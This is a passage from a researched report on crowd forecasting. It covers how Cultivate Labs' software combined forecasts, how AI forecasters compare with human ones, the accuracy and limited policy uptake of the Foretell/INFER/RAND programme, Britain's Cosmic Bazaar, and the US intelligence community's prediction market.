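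Choosing the signals is a research problem. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes how Foretell chose them for the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Staff asked officials, people in industry and academics what shaped the relationship and how they would measure it. They then asked the same people to forecast each measure. Those who expected the relationship to improve also forecast half a billion dollars more in 2024 defence contracts for the five biggest technology companies than those who didn't.

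This makes contracts a promising signal, because the optimists and the pessimists expect different numbers and the actual number will be closer to what one group expected. But the interviews show only that these people associate contracts with a better relationship. They could be wrong. For example, spending could rise under old agreements while the two parties fall out over new ones.

### Putting the answers back together

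Analysts combine the forecasts into a dashboard, report or index, a step Cultivate calls recomposition. This is the hardest part of the method to defend, because someone has to judge how much each signal matters.

Suppose the crowd gives an 80% chance that the factories open on time, 30% that the country trains enough engineers and 40% that American firms stay ahead in chip design. An analyst who gives the factories half the weight and splits the rest equally gets an index of 57.5. Another analyst, who thinks engineers are the bottleneck, gives them 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, and gets 42. A reader might conclude from the first index that things are going fairly well and from the second that they aren't, even though the forecasts are the same. Neither index is the probability that the United States will regain its lead.

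Signals can also depend on each other. A new factory is of little use without engineers, so an official may want to know the chance of getting both. The separate forecasts of 80% for the factories and 30% for the engineers only narrow that chance to between 10% and 30%. To get a single figure, the crowd would also have to answer a conditional question, such as how likely there are to be enough engineers if the factories open. If that answer were 35%, the chance of both would be 35% of 80%, or 28%.

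According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, senior managers, data analysts and subject experts help decide how the forecasts fit together. Siegel began selling prediction markets because managers filtered what reached the top of a company. In recomposition, managers regain some of that influence, because they help decide which of the crowd's answers count. Nobody can score the weights the way forecasters are scored, because there is no date on which "semiconductor leadership" turns out to be true or false. A client could at least fix the weights before seeing any forecasts, or publish the result under several sets of weights so that readers can see how much it changes.

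### The turn to AI

Siegel's biography at the Belfer Center describes Cultivate as collecting "human and AI-supported forecasts", and Dawson writes that the company now builds its product around pooled opinions and "AI-assisted forecasting". Both phrases could mean that people use AI to research a question before they answer it, or that AI programs submit their own forecasts. Siegel has said little in public about AI. The difference matters for a consensus because programs built on the same few models are likely to make the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove shared mistakes.

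On public questions, AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026, using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. But the gap has also almost closed on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people and bots compete on new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding more bots is no substitute for choosing good ones. According to Gardner,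 in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, a bot made by the start-up Mantic came fourth in a Metaculus tournament and outperformed a weighted average of all the human forecasters.

AI forecasts are also cheap. Alexander paid $8 for one that took five minutes, far less than Yagudin and colleagues' estimate for the staff time spent on one question in a company's internal market. Cultivate's clients may soon struggle to justify the cost of a human crowd for questions about elections or chip exports. Siegel's original business is safer, because an AI that searches the web has no access to the fault a tester found yesterday or to what the staff believe.

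Issue decomposition could gain the most from AI forecasting, since analysts could follow many more signals than a crowd has time to forecast. They would still need conditional forecasts to know how one signal affects another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists whether AI can make such forecasts as the first remaining challenge.

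## What did the government programmes on Cultivate's software achieve?

Companies seldom publish their employees' forecasts, so outsiders cannot check most of the forecasts made on Cultivate's software. One government programme is easier to judge because it ran on a public website, and its archive includes both the crowd's forecasts and the outcomes. It lasted about six years, under three names and three hosts.

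### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started the programme in early 2020 as a pilot called Foretell. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) described CSET's three scenarios for the AI industry and relations between the United States and China. In one, the two countries stay in a tense balance; in another, tensions ease as AI grows into a global industry; in the third, globalisation breaks down and AI becomes increasingly national. CSET used forecasts of near-term events to help answer big questions like these, and Cultivate supplied the software.

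In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory, ran INFER with Cultivate, which also built and operated the website. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provided the seed funding. ARLIS's chief scientist, Adam Russell (2022), told forecasters in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that American officials would define the questions and that the results would directly support decisions on policy and resources.

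Siegel presented forecasting for INFER as a civic contribution. In Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, he compared it to voting, to commenting on proposed rules and to filing court briefs, and asked how often citizens "get to help the government 'skate to where the puck is going'". Anyone could join, and talented forecasters could earn a few hundred dollars a month. Siegel's comparison holds only if officials used the forecasts, because voters know that their votes will be counted.

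The public site was supposed to be the first of three. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) expected two more to open later in 2022 for staff at civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In February 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified sites as something INFER had hoped to add in future. The sites for government staff were therefore well behind schedule, if they were still planned.

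That month INFER moved to RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises governments. RAND relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative and wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Cultivate still helped to run the site. By August 2026 a read-only archive had replaced the site. The RAND Forecasting Initiative announced there that the programme had ended, but gave no date or reason.

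The closure came after 8 December 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that a participant was still updating forecasts that day. At the time, the site listed a question about whether anyone would train an AI model of a certain size before June 2027, so whoever posted it probably expected the programme to last longer.

According to the archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. The programme published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Some of the other 111 presumably had no outcome yet when the site closed.

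These totals span seven seasons, starting before RAND became host. The site's list of seasons starts in 2020, so the last was 2026 if each season was a calendar year. Russell counted more than 2,000 forecasters in January 2022, so over half of all the forecasters may have joined while the programme was still a Georgetown pilot.

### How accurate was the crowd?

The site used the Brier score, on the scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. For a question with several possible answers, the score adds up the squared errors on all of them.

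In 2023, for example, INFER asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5, the successor to its GPT-4 language model, by the end of the year. On 22 May the crowd put the chance at 4%, Frick (2023) reported in *INFER forecasters*. One forecaster, who gave it 1%, pointed to the long gaps between earlier models and the effort a new one would take. The crowd's final forecast was 2%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year.

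The May forecast was off by 0.04 on "yes" and by 0.04 on "no", and squaring both errors and adding them gives a score of 0.0032. The final forecast of 2% scored 0.0008. If OpenAI had done what forecasters thought unlikely, the final forecast would have scored 1.92, close to the worst possible score of 2.

This was a good forecast, but an easy one. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so an official who read the news would have learned little from the crowd.

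Other technology questions were harder. The crowd did well on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022) and on *Before 30 September 2022, will the US President sign legislation*, about funding for advanced chip packaging. It did badly on *What percentage of contributions to Github's "very high impact" AI projects* (2022), about Europe's share of work on popular open software, and on *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), about chip sales to China. The table shows how the crowd's final forecasts scored against a forecast that gave every answer the same probability.

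| Question | Probability given to what happened | Crowd's Brier score | Score for equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 released in 2023? | 98% | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| US funding for chip packaging | 84% | 0.035 | 0.80 |
| AI publications from the EU | 84% | 0.043 | 0.67 |
| EU share of work on leading AI projects | 20% | 0.912 | 0.75 |
| US chip exports to China | 11% | 1.022 | 0.80 |

On the last two questions, someone who knew nothing and spread their forecast evenly would have beaten the crowd. The chip-export question was difficult because forecasting closed on 1 March 2021, four months before the end of the period in question. The miss on European software is harder to excuse. Forecasting stayed open until 1 January 2023, when the year was over, yet the crowd still put 80% on shares that turned out to be too high. (This simple scoring treats every wrong range as equally wrong. A gentler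 version would give some credit for a near miss.)

Five questions out of 298 are too few to show how accurate the crowd was overall. Final forecasts also tend to make a crowd look more accurate than it was, as closing prices did for Inkling's markets.

The site's leaderboards used a different measure, the relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd. If the crowd scores 0.50 on a question and a forecaster scores 0.30, her relative score in its simplest form is −0.20, and the minus sign means she beat the crowd. Comparing forecasters with the crowd makes it harder to climb the leaderboard by answering only easy questions. One forecaster's relative score on GPT-5 was −0.000163, almost exactly level with the crowd. Another scored 1.26 on whether the chip company Nvidia would buy its rival designer Arm, which means being confidently wrong about something the crowd got mostly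 right.

Forecasters could still rank high through luck. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's 2024 *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, seven of the top ten had answered only one question. The person in first place had answered 21, so their rank is much better evidence of skill.

A relative score also cannot show whether the crowd forecast well, because it only measures forecasters against the crowd. Showing that would require comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of government analysts or a simple statistical rule. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reported that one team was comparing the crowd with RAND's own analysts on China's ability to make chipmaking tools, but gave no result. It did report that 50 selected "Pro Forecasters" consistently outperformed the crowd in 2024. That fits the research on Inkling's markets and the Good Judgment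 polls, in which small groups of proven forecasters beat larger crowds. Officials who wanted the most accurate forecast should therefore have asked for the Pros' instead of the crowd's.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government had its own forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran to make intelligence analysis more rigorous. Civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts gave probabilities anonymously, and the site ranked them by accuracy. Their only reward was the satisfaction of ranking highly.

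Cosmic Bazaar started in 2020. According to figures Ciocca and colleagues quote from The Economist, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts by April 2021. The number of forecasts reached 19,000 that November. Ciocca and colleagues presented the programme as a possible model for the United States, but their evidence was mostly that many people took part. They published no accuracy scores for it and did not identify any decision it had influenced.

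The evidence that Cosmic Bazaar ran on Cultivate's software is indirect. CSET's site reproduces a press passage saying that Foretell "also uses the Cultivate platform". Given the "also", the writer had evidently just described another programme on the same software, which may well have been Cosmic Bazaar.

The two programmes worked together. In February 2023 INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, would put the same questions to their separate crowds, on topics including biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. The design was promising because a gap between the two consensus forecasts might show that British officials knew something the public didn't, or that the officials shared a blind spot. The organisers planned to look for such gaps, but they made the announcement before they had any to report.

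In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) looked for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. It wanted an off-the-shelf product, run as a service by the supplier, that could combine numerical forecasts on high-priority questions. Companies had until 22 September to express interest. This was an early inquiry, not a contract, and it is unclear whether Cultivate or anyone else won the work. The inquiry shows that part of the British government still wanted crowd forecasts four years after Cosmic Bazaar began.

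### The intelligence market that few analysts cited

In 2010, long before INFER, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Staff traded in points, and about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts over ten years.

In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) asked why the agencies had made so little use of the market. They report that its forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, though David Mandel, in a commentary that Ciocca and colleagues cite, thought it was too soon to tell. Yet finished intelligence reports cited crowd forecasts only about twice a year. One interviewee estimated that between 10 and 20 reports had cited the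 market over its lifetime. On that estimate, the market produced at least 9,500 forecasts for each report that cited it.

The market also lacked a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a finished system was not its job, and the funding expired in 2020.

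The researchers interviewed 25 national-security professionals who knew the market or the forecasting tournament that IARPA ran alongside it. They asked how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers under five possible obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
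| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that users could not see into | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" covered several complaints. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts used, and analysts gained nothing professionally by citing them. Some may have feared the market because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior one's and left a record of who had been wrong. Siegel had seen the same fear in senior managers who stopped corporate pilots.

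Those who mentioned a lack of interest often doubted that the numbers mattered. One argued that most important foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third said that people who read intelligence reports struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market did not summarise systematically. One analyst had assumed that the people on the platform were bored and "did not have an actual job".

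These are opinions from people the researchers mostly found through earlier forecasting projects, so they probably liked the method more than their colleagues did. If anything, that makes their account of its failure more believable, but it doesn't establish which obstacle mattered most.

It is unclear who supplied the market's software. In 2015 Washingtonian listed unnamed intelligence agencies among the customers of Inkling, Siegel's first company, so Inkling is a plausible candidate. Better software would probably not have saved the market, because only two of the 25 interviewees mentioned ease of use, and one of those mainly doubted that the forecasts had any value.

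Many interviewees wanted a senior champion instead, preferably one with a budget, who would ask to see the crowd's forecast in every relevant report. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents worried that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. Siegel had proposed nearly the same rule for company managers.

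### Did officials use INFER's forecasts?

INFER's design addressed some of these complaints. Officials helped choose the questions, which should have made the answers more relevant, and forecasters explained their reasoning. The staff also sent officials regular reports. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists 27 between March 2022 and May 2024, each on a particular issue such as AI competition, microelectronics or the war in Ukraine. Separate alerts went out when a forecast moved sharply, for example on protests in Lebanon and Chinese chip production.

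In one series, the staff reported every month from October 2023 to May 2024 on whether Iran would develop a nuclear weapon. The eight reports suggest that somebody in government wanted them, or at least that nobody asked the staff to stop. They don't show whether the series changed anyone's view of Iran.

The programme described its influence in broad terms. INFER listed the intelligence community and the Defense and State departments among those it supported. In its review of 2024, RAND counted 32,565 forecasts from people in 66 countries and described several research projects. One team used forecasts to study Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections. The team working on Chinese chipmaking expected its results to "help inform proposed policy actions", and researchers on African security planned to use forecasts in future commentaries. An unnamed government body was using other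 forecasts to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.

This is better than two citations a year, because researchers had at least built forecasts into their work. But most of the benefits RAND described were still to come, and the review doesn't name a policy that changed. RAND was also promoting its own programme. In May 2025, RAND (2025) was still describing the initiative mainly by what it aimed to do for decision-makers.

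INFER never solved the problem of ownership either. Ciocca and colleagues had recommended putting a forecasting platform in a central intelligence office and writing forecasts into the rules for analysts. The public programme instead passed from one outside institution to another. Its hosts could send officials a report, but they had no power to make an analyst respond to it. (Open Philanthropy paid for that roadmap as well as for INFER's launch, and Horowitz co-wrote both the roadmap and the study of the intelligence market, so the two are not independent verdicts.)

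RAND still sees value in the method. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting to the techniques that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts who made forecasts as part of an assessment wouldn't have to be persuaded to open a separate website. A senior official would still need to adopt the proposal.

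RAND has archived the public programme's accuracy rankings and scored questions, but does not mention keeping the reports that went to officials. Researchers will therefore find it much easier to check the crowd's predictions than to learn who read them. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought that a few stories of forecasts changing senior officials' decisions would win over more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy, but RAND's review of 2024 included no such story.
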